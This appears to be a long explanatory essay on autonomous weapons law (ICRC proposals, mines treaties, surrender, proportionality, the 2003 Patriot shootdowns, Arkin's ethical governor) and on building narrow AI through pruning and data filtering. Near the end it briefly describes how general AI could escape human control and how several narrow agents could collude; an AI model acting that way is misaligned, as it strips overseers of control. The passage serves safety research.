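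Of all targets, people have the least stable legal status. A soldier can become protected from attack within seconds, by surrendering or by falling unconscious from a wound. A civilian's status can also depend on motive. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. The thief is a lawful target during the theft if the motive is to help the other side, but not if it is private gain. A weapon's sensors could record the same movements in both cases, so a target profile based on those movements would be wrong in one of them. The ICRC wants a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

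### What happened with mines

A mine that explodes on contact is a crude autonomous weapon, so the long history of rules on mines is a test of these ideas. The ICRC traces the rules back to 1907, when states agreed that automatic contact mines at sea must become harmless once their users lose control of them. States adopted a first treaty on landmines in 1980 and strengthened it in 1996 with requirements to fence and monitor minefields and to limit how long some mines stay active.

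These rules limited where and for how long people could use mines. A large majority of states soon decided that such limits were not enough for anti-personnel mines, which are set off by a person, and in 1997 they agreed to ban them altogether. They did not ban anti-vehicle mines, so the treaty's ban depends on the class of target. The ICRC reports far fewer mine victims since then, though some military powers have refused to give up the weapon before their rivals do. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty.

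Canning also cited the huge international debate about anti-personnel mines, and the much smaller one about anti-tank mines, as evidence of the importance of targeting weapons instead of the people using them. But by Canning's own account, the main problem with anti-personnel mines was that they stayed deadly for decades in places where civilians lived. That problem comes from when and where a mine is active, so an anti-tank mine that lasts for decades under a country road has it too. Anti-tank mines do have the real benefit that far fewer things are heavy enough to set them off, but a bus full of villagers still can.

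The history shows that states can agree on a rule about classes of target and that many armies will follow it, but it gives less support to the idea that restricting a weapon to vehicles makes it safe. The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) combines several limits. It allows certain weapons that scatter smaller explosives only if each weapon contains fewer than ten of them and each explosive detects and attacks a single object. The explosives must also be able to destroy and deactivate themselves.

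### Why limits on targets need limits on setting

A weapon that may attack only tanks will sometimes mistake other vehicles for tanks. How often depends on its profile and on how many other vehicles are nearby. Suppose an army releases a weapon over an area with 20 enemy tanks. The profile matches 95% of tanks and wrongly matches 1% of civilian vehicles. The table compares an area with many civilian vehicles to one with almost none.

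| | 2,000 civilian vehicles | 20 civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks that match the profile | 19 | 19 |
| Civilian vehicles that match the profile | 20 | 0.2 |
| Proportion of matches that are wrong | 51% | 1% |

In the busy area, a match is slightly more likely to be a civilian vehicle than a tank, even though the profile is right about 99% of civilian vehicles. In general, with T real targets, N civilian vehicles, a detection rate of d and a false-match rate of f,

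**proportion of matches that are wrong = fN / (fN + dT)**

Reducing N lowers the expected number of wrong matches as much as reducing the false-match rate by the same factor. To reach 0.2 wrong matches among 2,000 civilian vehicles, engineers would have to cut the false-match rate from 1% to 0.01%. A commander could get the same result by using the existing weapon where there is a hundredth as much civilian traffic.

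Duration also matters, because a weapon that is active for longer examines more civilian vehicles. If 20 different ones pass through the area every hour, the weapon examines 20 in one hour and 2,000 in 100 hours. Limiting the weapon to three strikes in the busy area reduces the average number of civilian vehicles it hits from 20 to about one and a half, but the chance that any particular strike is wrong stays at 51%.

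Results in real conditions could be worse than these figures suggest. A false-match rate comes from tests, and the vehicles in a war zone may differ from those tested. Errors can also cluster. If one model of farm tractor fits the profile, every tractor of that model will too, and a region where farmers favor that model could have far more than 1% of its vehicles at risk. The enemy may also try to deceive the weapon.

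For these reasons, the ICRC would combine its rule about targets with several others. It would limit an autonomous weapon's operating time, area and number of strikes, and would allow its use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. A human user would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off as far as feasible, and otherwise the weapon would have to destroy or disable itself.

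The requirement that civilians be absent does the most to remove a value judgment. If 20 civilian vehicles are in the area, somebody has to decide whether destroying 19 tanks justifies a one-in-five chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. Nobody has to make that choice if there are no civilians, much as nobody has to choose between the workers and the child if the railway keeps everyone off the line. The choice returns if a family drives into the area an hour after the weapon is activated, so the commander has to judge how likely that is.

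### The positions of states and campaigners

The ICRC's proposals are stricter than most armies' rules, but the ICRC says they largely match what armies already do. Armies typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians, and almost always with a human supervisor. Mines are the main exception. The ICRC argues that weapons are easier to prohibit before armies depend on them, and cites the 1868 declaration against certain exploding bullets and the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, both of which states agreed to before anyone had used the weapons in battle.

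Article 36 also wants to ban systems that target people, systems that can change their own conditions for using force, and systems whose conditions for using force users cannot effectively understand. For all other systems, it wants users to be legally responsible for understanding the weapon and for controlling where and for how long it operates. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, likewise wants a binding treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people.

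The United States prefers voluntary rules. The Defense Department's policy, Directive 3000.09, requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under the January 2023 version, senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. The directive exempts some human-supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by attacking objects rather than people. American policy therefore uses the same distinction as Canning, but only to decide which weapons need extra review, and it does not prohibit autonomous weapons that attack people.

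Russia argues that existing law already governs autonomous weapons. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that an earlier Russian paper argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defense interests. The ICRC agrees that existing law applies and thinks that careful legal review would lead to many of the limits it proposes. It wants a treaty because states disagree about what existing law requires. An army that reads the law less strictly could attack repurposed trucks with autonomous weapons and consider this lawful.

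The military case against strict limits is serious. Canning's objection to assigning one operator to each weapon grows stronger as the number of drones increases. An enemy can also jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, which makes the drone useless if it has to wait for permission. Article 36 itself lists advantages that armies see in profile-based weapons. These weapons can attack targets whose exact location is unknown, and they may do so faster and more precisely, or with less force, than other weapons.

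A rule that allows autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature could also tempt armies to move more of their ammunition in civilian trucks, since those trucks would be safe from autonomous attack and marked military vehicles would not. This would put civilians in greater danger. The best reply is that a person could still find the ammunition truck and decide to attack it with another weapon. Whether that is enough depends on how often a person could do so in time.

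### The November 2026 conference

States have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member countries make decisions by consensus. A group of government experts had a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", according to the United Nations (2025). The group adopted its final report on September 4, 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to start negotiations based on the group's text.

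At the treaty's review conference in Geneva that November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on new rules. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* puts the number of supporters at 98 halfway through the conference, though Jurist describes these states as supporting a binding agreement or being open to negotiating one. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

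The conference ended early on November 21 with a compromise. The experts received a mandate to develop an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states postponed the decision on whether it will be legally binding. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, described the outcome as a mandate "to begin drafting an instrument" and a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

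Moving from "elements of an instrument" to an instrument is progress, but small progress after so many years, and any member can still block the result. No treaty currently restricts autonomous weapons in general to objects that are military by nature. Each army decides which targets its weapons may select, within its own reading of the law of war.

### Whether permitted targets are widening

The ICRC warns that the customary limits are weakening. It points to military interest in a broader range of targets and situations, and the development of offensive weapons such as loitering munitions, drones that circle an area and then dive onto a target. It also cites a 2021 report by a United Nations panel on Libya. The panel described forces using drones and loitering munitions to hunt down supply convoys and retreating fighters, but did not establish that any of them had chosen its own target.

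The evidence from more recent wars is also only suggestive. Reuters reports growing alarm over the use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, cites activists who say that armed forces have used drones that can strike independently, but only in a few instances so far. Neither report identifies what kinds of target these weapons selected.

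Many drones with AI are not autonomous weapons by the ICRC's definition, so the change is easy to overestimate. A drone may steer itself, or keep following a vehicle that its operator chose before the radio link failed, but in both cases a person has selected the target. The important change comes when an operator sends a drone to an area to attack whatever matches its target profile. Outsiders often cannot tell from a video which kind of weapon they are watching, because the final dive could look the same.

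An army can also make that change easily. A navy that wanted its CAPTOR mines to attack merchant ships would have had to redesign a weapon that detected submarines by sound. On a drone that recognizes objects in camera images, adding pickup trucks to a target list that contains only tanks may take only a software update. If armies start to rely on such updates, states will be negotiating about weapons already in use, as they did with landmines, rather than weapons not yet used in battle, as they did with blinding lasers.

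## When a permitted target still calls for judgment

A list of permitted targets limits what a weapon may attack, but attacking something on the list can still be wrong. An autonomous weapon might attack only tanks and never mistake a civilian vehicle for one. But if its sensors detect only a tank's shape and engine heat, it can't determine whether the crew is trying to surrender, whether a strike would kill a family nearby, or whether destroying the tank would bring any military benefit.

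### Surrender and wounded crews

The law of war forbids attacks on people who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, because they are wounded, sick, unconscious or surrendering. Restricting a weapon to attacking objects doesn't keep these people safe because, as Article 36 points out, a weapon meant to destroy an object can also kill people inside or beside it.

A 1977 treaty protects anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape. But states have never agreed on a single sign of surrender. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may also produce much the same sensor data as one about to shoulder it and fire.

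In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Sparrow (2015) grants that a machine can distinguish a tank from a car, but asks whether it can also recognize that the tank's crew has given up.

1. Soldiers must not attack enemies who have clearly surrendered.
2. The signs of surrender vary with the country, the type of unit and the situation, so recognizing surrender means recognizing an intention.
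3. Enemies sometimes fake surrender, so an observer must also judge whether the intention is real.
4. Machines will probably be poor at judging intentions for years or even decades.
5. Using an autonomous weapon is therefore morally doubtful wherever its targets might surrender and nobody else can check whether they have.

Step 4 is the most outdated. In 2015, Sparrow wrote that even the best computer vision could not reliably recognize objects from a moving machine in natural light. Machines have become much better at this, and a current system could probably recognize raised hands in a clear video. Better vision does less to answer step 3, because people can't always tell a real surrender from a fake one either. Somebody still has to make a value judgment about how much danger their own troops should accept to spare enemies who might be surrendering.

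Surrender is easier to recognize when it comes from a vehicle, because crews use more standardized signals. Sparrow reports that a tank crew typically turns the turret backward, opens the hatches and stands on or beside the tank. A submarine can surface with a white flag and its crew on deck, or announce its surrender by underwater telephone. Ships use flags and lights. Sparrow thinks machines might recognize all of these. In air-to-air combat, pilots have no widely accepted way to surrender, so a weapon that attacks only aircraft in flight would have no standard surrender signal to recognize.

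However, a weapon can respond only to signals its sensors detect. A missile that homes in on radar transmissions won't detect a white flag outside the operators' cabin, and a wounded crew may give no signal. A tank that has stopped with its engine running could contain soldiers waiting in ambush or soldiers too badly hurt to climb out. The weapon would detect the same signals in both cases, so its rule fails the test for a scope limit.

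Armies could try to give machines a way to detect surrender. Sparrow considers an electronic beacon that sends an agreed surrender signal. Armies could plausibly fit beacons to aircraft, ships and armored vehicles, but few militias would have them. The weapon would also still have to interpret other signs of surrender unless armies agreed that only the beacon counted, and under that rule a crew whose beacon had broken could not surrender to the weapon.

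Without a reliable signal, the person who activates the weapon makes the judgment beforehand, by accepting some chance that the weapon will kill people who are out of the fight. A supervisor can make that judgment later only if they have a clear view of the tank and enough time to stop the strike.

### One tank in three places

Even if the crew is still fighting, a strike may do too much harm to civilians. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The same tank, with the same target profile, can therefore be lawful to attack in one place and unlawful in another.

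| Where the tank is | Civilian deaths a strike would probably cause | Who makes the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Open desert | 0 | Nobody has to, because there is no civilian harm to weigh |
| A village street | 2 | A supervisor during the attack, or a commander who sets a rule for villages before activation |
| A hospital yard | 30 | A commander before activation, by marking hospitals on the weapon's map |

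The village is the hardest of the three. Many commanders would judge that two civilian deaths are not excessive if the tank is shelling a trapped company of soldiers, but they might judge the same two deaths excessive if it is waiting for a spare part. The number of deaths can change too, since children may be walking home past the tank at three o'clock and the street may be empty by four. A computer could estimate how many people a strike would kill, but no measurement can determine how many deaths destroying the tank would justify.

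The hospital looks easier because thirty deaths would almost certainly be excessive for one tank. A map also works fairly well for hospitals, since most don't move, but it won't show a clinic that doctors opened in a school last week. The commander must also count indirect harm. The ICRC includes any that is reasonably foreseeable, however long after the strike it occurs, such as the deaths of patients because the strike cut off the hospital's power.

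A tank can drive through all three places in an afternoon. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 95% chance that the weapon will find it in the desert, a 4% chance that it will be in the village and a 1% chance that it will be in the hospital yard. The average number of civilian deaths is

**0.95 × 0 + 0.04 × 2 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.38**

Under the ICRC's rule, every possible strike must be lawful, and here one foreseeable strike would kill thirty people. The commander would have to keep the weapon away from the hospital or not use it, even though an average of less than one death might seem acceptable for a tank. This is a good rule for autonomous weapons, because a low average can include a strike that any careful person would have held back.

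States also disagree about how to measure military advantage. Several, including Britain and Germany, measure it for an attack as a whole rather than for each part. The ICRC accepts this for coordinated strikes, such as when a group of weapons destroys radars as part of one assault on an enemy's air defenses, but says the user must otherwise assess each strike separately. A weapon might find and attack twenty tanks in a day. If its user could weigh the harm from each strike against the combined value of all twenty targets, almost any harm would look small.

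### Targets not worth destroying

A tank is military by nature, but attacking it is lawful only if destroying it would bring a definite advantage at the time. Suppose a retreating army has blown up all the bridges over a river, leaving a tank that is almost out of fuel stranded on the wrong side. Two crew members are running its engine to keep warm. Lawyers could argue about whether the tank still matters to the fighting, but the weapon would detect a tank with a hot engine and strike it.

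An attack can also be lawful and still make a war worse. The ICRC lists escalation among the dangers of autonomous weapons. For example, a navy might release a weapon at noon to attack enemy warships until six. If the two governments then agree to stop fighting at four and nobody can reach the weapon, it may sink a ship at five and restart the war. An enemy may also use the same radar to direct its anti-aircraft missiles and to watch for a nuclear attack. Destroying that radar would help the attacker's pilots, but the enemy's leaders might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming.

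A commander can settle some of these cases before activation, by excluding particular radars or shortening the mission. But political leaders should decide how much risk of a wider war to accept, and their answer may change within hours. Leaving that decision to them requires a working link to the weapon.

### Disguise and deception

Enemies will adapt to whatever rule a weapon follows. If a crew knows that the weapon identifies tanks by engine heat, the crew can hide the heat, or put a heater inside a canvas decoy tank and place it beside a school. Destroying the decoy gains the weapon's user nothing and may kill children. The ICRC therefore requires users to understand how a weapon will respond to deception as well as how it works in normal conditions.

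Rules that protect civilians can also give an enemy places to hide. If a weapon never fires within 300 yards of a hospital, the enemy can protect a tank from it by parking in the hospital yard. The law of war forbids an army to use a hospital as a shield, but the patients aren't responsible for the army's violation. The commander then has to either let the tank escape or loosen the rule, and deciding which requires weighing lives against military advantage, the judgment the rule was supposed to settle.

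Sparrow points out that soldiers could also exploit a weapon that spares any unit that appears to surrender, by surrendering whenever it arrives and fighting again when it leaves. DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* divides surrender into an attempt, the processing of it by the other side, and its completion. A missile can't take prisoners, so even a sincere surrender to one would remain an attempt. Sparrow thinks that if no enemy soldiers are near enough to take custody of those surrendering, they would be entitled to rejoin the war after a reasonable time. Their enemies might then suspect that every surrender to a machine is a trick.

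A commander can prepare for known tricks before activating the weapon. A supervisor might notice a new trick, but a canvas tank that looks real on the weapon's camera may also fool a supervisor watching through it.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

A weapon can also misidentify its target when nobody is trying to deceive it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, Patriot had the narrow task of stopping ballistic missiles and no assigned role in attacking aircraft. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar.

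On the night of March 22, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent a signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, got no reply and fired. Both men in the Tornado died. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that U.S. Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence.

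The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the many contributing causes that Britain's inquiry found. The Tornado's identification system had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The Patriot battery had not loaded one set of identification codes, and its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the Patriot crew lacked a full picture of the airspace. The Patriot's criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles were very broad because programmers had based them on the many types worldwide. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. If the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

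The second loss came on April 2, when two Patriot batteries and a command center mistook a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala for an Iraqi missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes how each site's report made the others more confident. The command center ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Patriot did its main job well. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The batteries shot down only about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 missions, but with so many missions, even that rate was too high. Of the 11 American Patriot engagements, 2, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft.

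These were mistakes of fact, and a perfect sensor would have prevented them. But the people who chose the criteria had also made a value judgment. Broad criteria catch more incoming missiles and put more friendly aircraft at risk, just as a low threshold in a screening test catches more tumors and raises more false alarms. Whoever programmed the criteria to cover missiles found anywhere in the world had accepted extra danger to pilots to protect against weapons that Iraq might not have had.

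People can make the same sort of mistake without a computer's recommendation. In a third incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery because he or she mistook it for an enemy missile system. The US Army says the aircraft was an F-16 and nobody was hurt.

### Empty areas and short missions

Using a weapon only where there are no civilians, as the ICRC proposes, removes the proportionality judgment as long as civilians stay out of the area. An army can choose a desert or a stretch of open sea, or fence off an area and move people out. But judgments about surrender and escalation remain, since a tank crew can surrender in a desert and sinking a warship at sea can escalate a conflict.

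Article 36 warns that clearing an inhabited area may also force people who remain to show that they are not targets, even though the law requires the attacker to show that they are. If a farmer stays to feed his animals, a commander who has ordered everyone out may be too quick to assume that anything moving on the farm is military.

An army can also avoid the problem of surrender by attacking only machines with nobody inside. Sparrow thought this would leave little reason to develop autonomous weapons. That prediction looks weaker now. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes broad use of increasingly autonomous systems in the war between Russia and Ukraine, so a weapon that attacked only drones would have many targets. A weapon that attacked only unmanned tanks would be harder to build, because they may look exactly like manned ones.

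Shortening the mission helps when there are people inside the target. Sparrow compares weapons on a "tight leash" with weapons on a "long leash". A heavy torpedo, which is on a tight leash, may run for up to forty minutes before it hits. If the ship surrenders in that time, its sinking is a tragedy, but the officer who fired at a lawful target has done nothing wrong. An underwater drone on a long leash might hunt every military ship in a wide area and strike one months after its release, without anyone having checked whether that ship's crew had surrendered.

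The number of possible targets matters as well as the time. If each tank crew has a 1% chance of surrendering while the weapon is active, the chance that at least one of ten crews does so is

**1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%**

assuming that the crews act independently. A commander who checks one tank and fires at it has considered that crew. A commander who releases a weapon over ten has only estimated a risk.

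Sparrow is undecided about whether a low enough risk would make the long leash acceptable. One objection is that soldiers owe reasonable care to each person they may kill, and that a good average doesn't fulfill this duty. Another comes from the rule against ordering that there be no survivors. A commander who wishes the weapon could recognize surrender hasn't broken this rule if it only forbids deliberately denying people the chance to surrender, but may have broken it if it requires armies to protect that chance. The objection about individual care seems stronger for a weapon that waits for months than for one that hits in minutes, because with the faster weapon a person can still look at the target first.

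Whoever activates the weapon still has to make a judgment, but a short mission lets them make it with better information. A short mission also limits how long the weapon can wait for a target that nobody has found yet, and that ability to wait is much of what armies want from these weapons.

### Supervisors who can stop the weapon

A supervisor can deal with cases nobody foresaw, such as a surrender or a new ceasefire. The ICRC argues that using a fast autonomous weapon doesn't excuse an army from taking precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If a slower missile would give someone time to call off the strike, the law may require the army to use it.

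*Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organization PAX, lists several reasons why people can supervise older defensive weapons. For example, the user is at the same location as the weapon and can notice when the situation changes, and the weapon has a simple target profile, such as a projectile in the sky. Newer weapons may travel far from their users, recognize more complex targets or work together in swarms, which makes supervision harder.

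The Patriot losses suggest that a nearby user and a simple target profile are not enough. The crews were with their batteries, watching for missiles, and in both cases people wrongly decided to fire. John Hawley, a researcher at the US Army Research Laboratory, examined why at an Army general's request. His *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) reports that operational tests had already shown that the system sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Developers didn't fully fix the problem, and operator training never covered it. The Army taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, and often put inexperienced people in key positions.

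This resembles the automation bias that Skitka and colleagues found in the laboratory, except that the Army's own training encouraged it. In Hawley's account, supervision is effective only if soldiers make the final decision. A soldier who accepts the computer's recommendation without questioning it isn't supervising. The Defense Science Board similarly called for more operator control and recommended that crews' training include surprises.

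A supervisor also needs information from a source that doesn't share the weapon's errors. If two batteries each misread 1% of aircraft independently, both will misread the same aircraft once in 10,000 cases. If they have the same flaw, both may misread it once in 100. At Karbala, the second battery's report made people more confident, but it added much less evidence than they thought. A visual sighting by another pilot would have been better evidence than a report from a third Patriot battery.

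Requiring permission for every strike would give people the most control, but Sparrow notes that it would remove two main advantages of autonomous weapons, their speed and their ability to work without a radio link. A weapon that must wait for approval would no longer be autonomous in the usual sense. A weapon that disables or destroys itself when the link fails can't make an unsupervised strike, but the army loses it whenever the enemy jams the link.

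### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has proposed building the laws of war into weapons. Arkin argues that robots could eventually behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers. Robots don't get angry or frightened, and they can quickly combine information from many sources. Arkin calls human conduct in war an "unfortunate low bar" because soldiers regularly commit atrocities under pressures that no person can handle well.

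Arkin and colleagues built a prototype called an ethical governor, named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast, and tested it in simulation. The ethical governor checks each proposed strike before the weapon can fire.

1. It checks whether the sensors have identified the target with enough certainty.
2. It checks the strike against stored prohibitions, such as a ban on attacking near a cultural landmark.
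3. It checks whether the rules for the mission require an attack.
4. It looks for the weapon and firing position that would destroy the target with the least unintended harm.
5. If that harm is still too great for the target's military importance, it tries a less powerful weapon, and holds fire if none is acceptable.

The governor would improve on a bare target profile by checking where the target is at the time of the strike. A commander who activates a weapon at noon must guess where a tank will be at three. If the tank has moved to a hospital yard by then, and the map shows the hospital, the governor would block the strike, even if the tank had just killed friends of the person who launched the weapon.

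But people have to make the hard value judgments before the mission, and the governor applies them to situations those people haven't seen. In the village, someone must already have stored one number for the tank's importance and another for how much harm would be too great. Someone must also have decided how certain the identification has to be, which means choosing which errors to accept. The design also depends on sensors identifying targets accurately in war. Even with a governor on board, the Patriot battery would have recorded an incoming missile and no friendly reply.

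Critics object to more than the engineering. Article 36 calls the governor an "imaginary techno-fix" and argues that applying the law is not the same as running a calculation. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, critics' main objection is that computers can't exercise the judgment needed to distinguish lawful from unlawful targets. Heller (2023) disputes the claim that only humans can comply with the laws of war. Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, concedes that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics admit, but argues that such targeting would still fail to respect the people it killed. If Sparrow is right, better sensors and rules would not make such killing acceptable.

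Arkin's comparison with soldiers also depends on which soldiers we compare machines with. Sparrow describes three standards for recognizing surrender. A machine might have to recognize it as well as soldiers actually do, as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or almost perfectly. The first standard appeals to anyone who mainly wants fewer deaths, since a machine that met it would kill no more surrendering people than soldiers do now. But armies already expect more of their soldiers, and it would be strange to give people who surrender less protection because the army had sent a machine.

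Researchers could test part of Arkin's claim by giving soldiers and machines the same recordings of real surrenders and counting the mistakes. They could not test the village case that way, because two experienced commanders who watched the same recording might disagree about whether the tank was worth two lives, and the researchers would have no correct answer to score them against.

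## Building a system that can do only its task

A geofence, a target list or Arkin's governor stops a system from doing something it could otherwise do. A designer can instead build a system that lacks the ability. A chess program can't write a threatening letter, whatever its user types, because it has no ability to use language. This limit doesn't depend on the program following a rule, and it still holds if someone steals a copy.

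Developers of the strongest AI systems rarely build them to do only one task. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, observe that the most competent AI systems in any one field are now general. A company that wants help writing software usually starts with a model that can also answer questions about Roman history and medical diagnosis. A narrower model would be cheaper to run, might have fewer dangerous abilities, and might be easier to understand and verify.

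### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre offers a framework for deciding which abilities to leave out of a system. He argues that advanced AI is most dangerous when it combines three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). People are effective because they combine these properties, and Aguirre thinks a system with all three at or above the level of top experts could replace people wholesale and escape their control. The table applies the framework roughly to four kinds of system.

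| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence at its task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Low | Low | High |
| A robotaxi | High | Low | High |
| A chatbot that only answers questions | Low | High | High |
| A system that could run any company unaided | High | High | High |

Aguirre wants developers to avoid the last row and build powerful "Tool AI" instead. Aguirre uses the term more broadly than Karnofsky does, to include narrow agents that people can control. Aguirre would encourage such systems partly through liability law. A developer whose system combined all three properties would have to pay for any harm it caused, even without negligence, while developers of more limited systems would have some protection from that liability.

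Bengio and colleagues argue that removing any one part of agency (intelligence, the ability to act or the pursuit of goals) would prevent most ways of losing control. Their Scientist AI has no goals, but they also consider agents that have goals and know very little. Developers could train such an agent on data for one task, such as driving a car or operating a robotic laboratory that searches for drugs, and let it act only within that task. They could also stop it from planning far ahead. Bengio and colleagues think these agents might be safe to operate if their abilities were limited enough, though some risk would remain. For example, several narrow agents could collude, and together they might have skills that none of them has alone.

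Both frameworks are about losing control of a system, which is a different problem from hard value judgments. A robotaxi is too narrow to take over a company, but its engineers still have to decide how closely it may pass a cyclist. A weapon that can recognize only tanks is even narrower, but it may encounter a tank parked in a village street, where firing could kill civilians.

### Training on narrow data

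The most direct way to build a narrow system is to train it from the start only on examples of its task. A network that has seen only photographs of retinas has had no chance to learn chemistry. This works in many fields, and Michaud and colleagues point out that a self-driving car does not need to learn from a vast collection of text. But they also found a narrow skill that networks could learn only alongside simpler ones.

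In one artificial task, a network receives a string of 0s and 1s and must work out whether certain positions contain an odd or even number of 1s, without being told which positions matter. In each of four simple versions, the answer depends on 4 of the 64 positions. In the combined version, it depends on all 16 positions used in the simple versions.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the combined version alone, and none learned it within two billion examples. When they trained 40 networks on the simple versions as well, 27 learned the combined one, typically within 200 million examples.

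The likely reason is that the simple versions divide the hard problem into steps. Let a, b, c and d be the answers to the four simple versions, with 1 for odd and 0 for even. Then

**the combined answer is odd exactly when a + b + c + d is odd**

A network that can already work out a, b, c and d only has to combine four numbers. But a network trained only on the combined version must find all 16 positions before it can do better than chance, and there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, compared with 635,376 ways to choose 4. Networks with two hidden layers, which have room for two steps of calculation, also learned the combined version much faster than networks with one.

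Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived, and they don't know how many real skills depend on one another so strongly. Language is a plausible case. A program that summarizes contracts needs to understand ordinary English, and in learning English from text it also learns a great deal about the world. A developer who wants a narrow system of this kind may have to build a general one first and then remove the abilities the task doesn't need.

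### Distillation and pruning

Engineers commonly use distillation or pruning to get a small, specialized network from a large, general one. In distillation, they train a small network to reproduce the large one's outputs on examples of the chosen task. In pruning, they delete the parts of the large network that matter least to that task, and usually train what is left to recover lost performance.

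Pruning would be an easy way to remove skills if each skill had its own neurons. To find out, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate groups of odd-or-even problems and tried to keep only one group. They gave each neuron a score based on the wanted problems,

**score = |average error without the neuron − average error with it|**

and deleted the neurons with the lowest scores first. Even when they had deleted as many as the wanted skill could spare, a little retraining often brought back some of the unwanted skill. The two skills shared neurons, though how much they shared varied from network to network.

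An extra round of training before pruning worked better. In this round, the network had to minimize

**average error on the wanted problems + λ × the total size of all neurons' weights**

where the size of a neuron's weights is the square root of the sum of their squares, and λ sets how much size counts. A neuron that contributes little to the wanted problems now costs more than it is worth, so training shrinks its weights toward zero. Afterward, Michaud and colleagues could delete more neurons, and they could no longer recover the unwanted skill however many or few they deleted. Engineers can therefore remove a skill thoroughly, at least from a small network whose skills they chose themselves.

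Michaud and colleagues then compared the methods on more realistic tasks. The first task was to create a small network that recognizes only even handwritten digits, with at least 97% accuracy. Pruning a large network that recognized all ten digits required less data and produced smaller networks than distillation or training from scratch. Pruned networks could reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, which the other two methods could not do reliably.

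They next tried to specialize a language model in predicting Python code. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, and compared it with models that they trained from scratch or distilled from a larger Llama model. For a given size and amount of data, pruning again did best, though they call this finding tentative. Deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the lowest-scoring parts, once they retrained the model for a while. This suggests that the model has no separate set of "Python" neurons, or at least none that they could identify with their scores.

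These two comparisons show that pruning is an efficient way to make a small network good at one thing, but not that the network can do only that thing, because Michaud and colleagues did not test the digit networks or the Python models on anything else. A company that pruned a model to limit its scope would have to run those tests itself, including after some retraining, because a skill that seems to be gone may come back.

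Nobody yet knows whether a narrow language model can do its task as well as a general one can. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, engineers should in principle be able to transfer only the ones the task requires. But if its ability comes from a single method of reasoning that it applies to everything, a narrow model that performs as well would need that method too, and could then apply it to other tasks.

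### Filtering data and unlearning

A developer who needs a general model can still try to leave particular knowledge out of it, for example by filtering the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological hazards before training. The resulting models were more than ten times as resistant to later training on the missing material as models whose developers had tried to suppress it after training. This is good evidence that a language model can lack a skill rather than just decline to use it. However, the filtered models could still use the dangerous information when someone supplied it in a prompt, so a model with a search tool might look it up. Filtering also requires developers to know what to exclude before an expensive round of training that they can't easily repeat.

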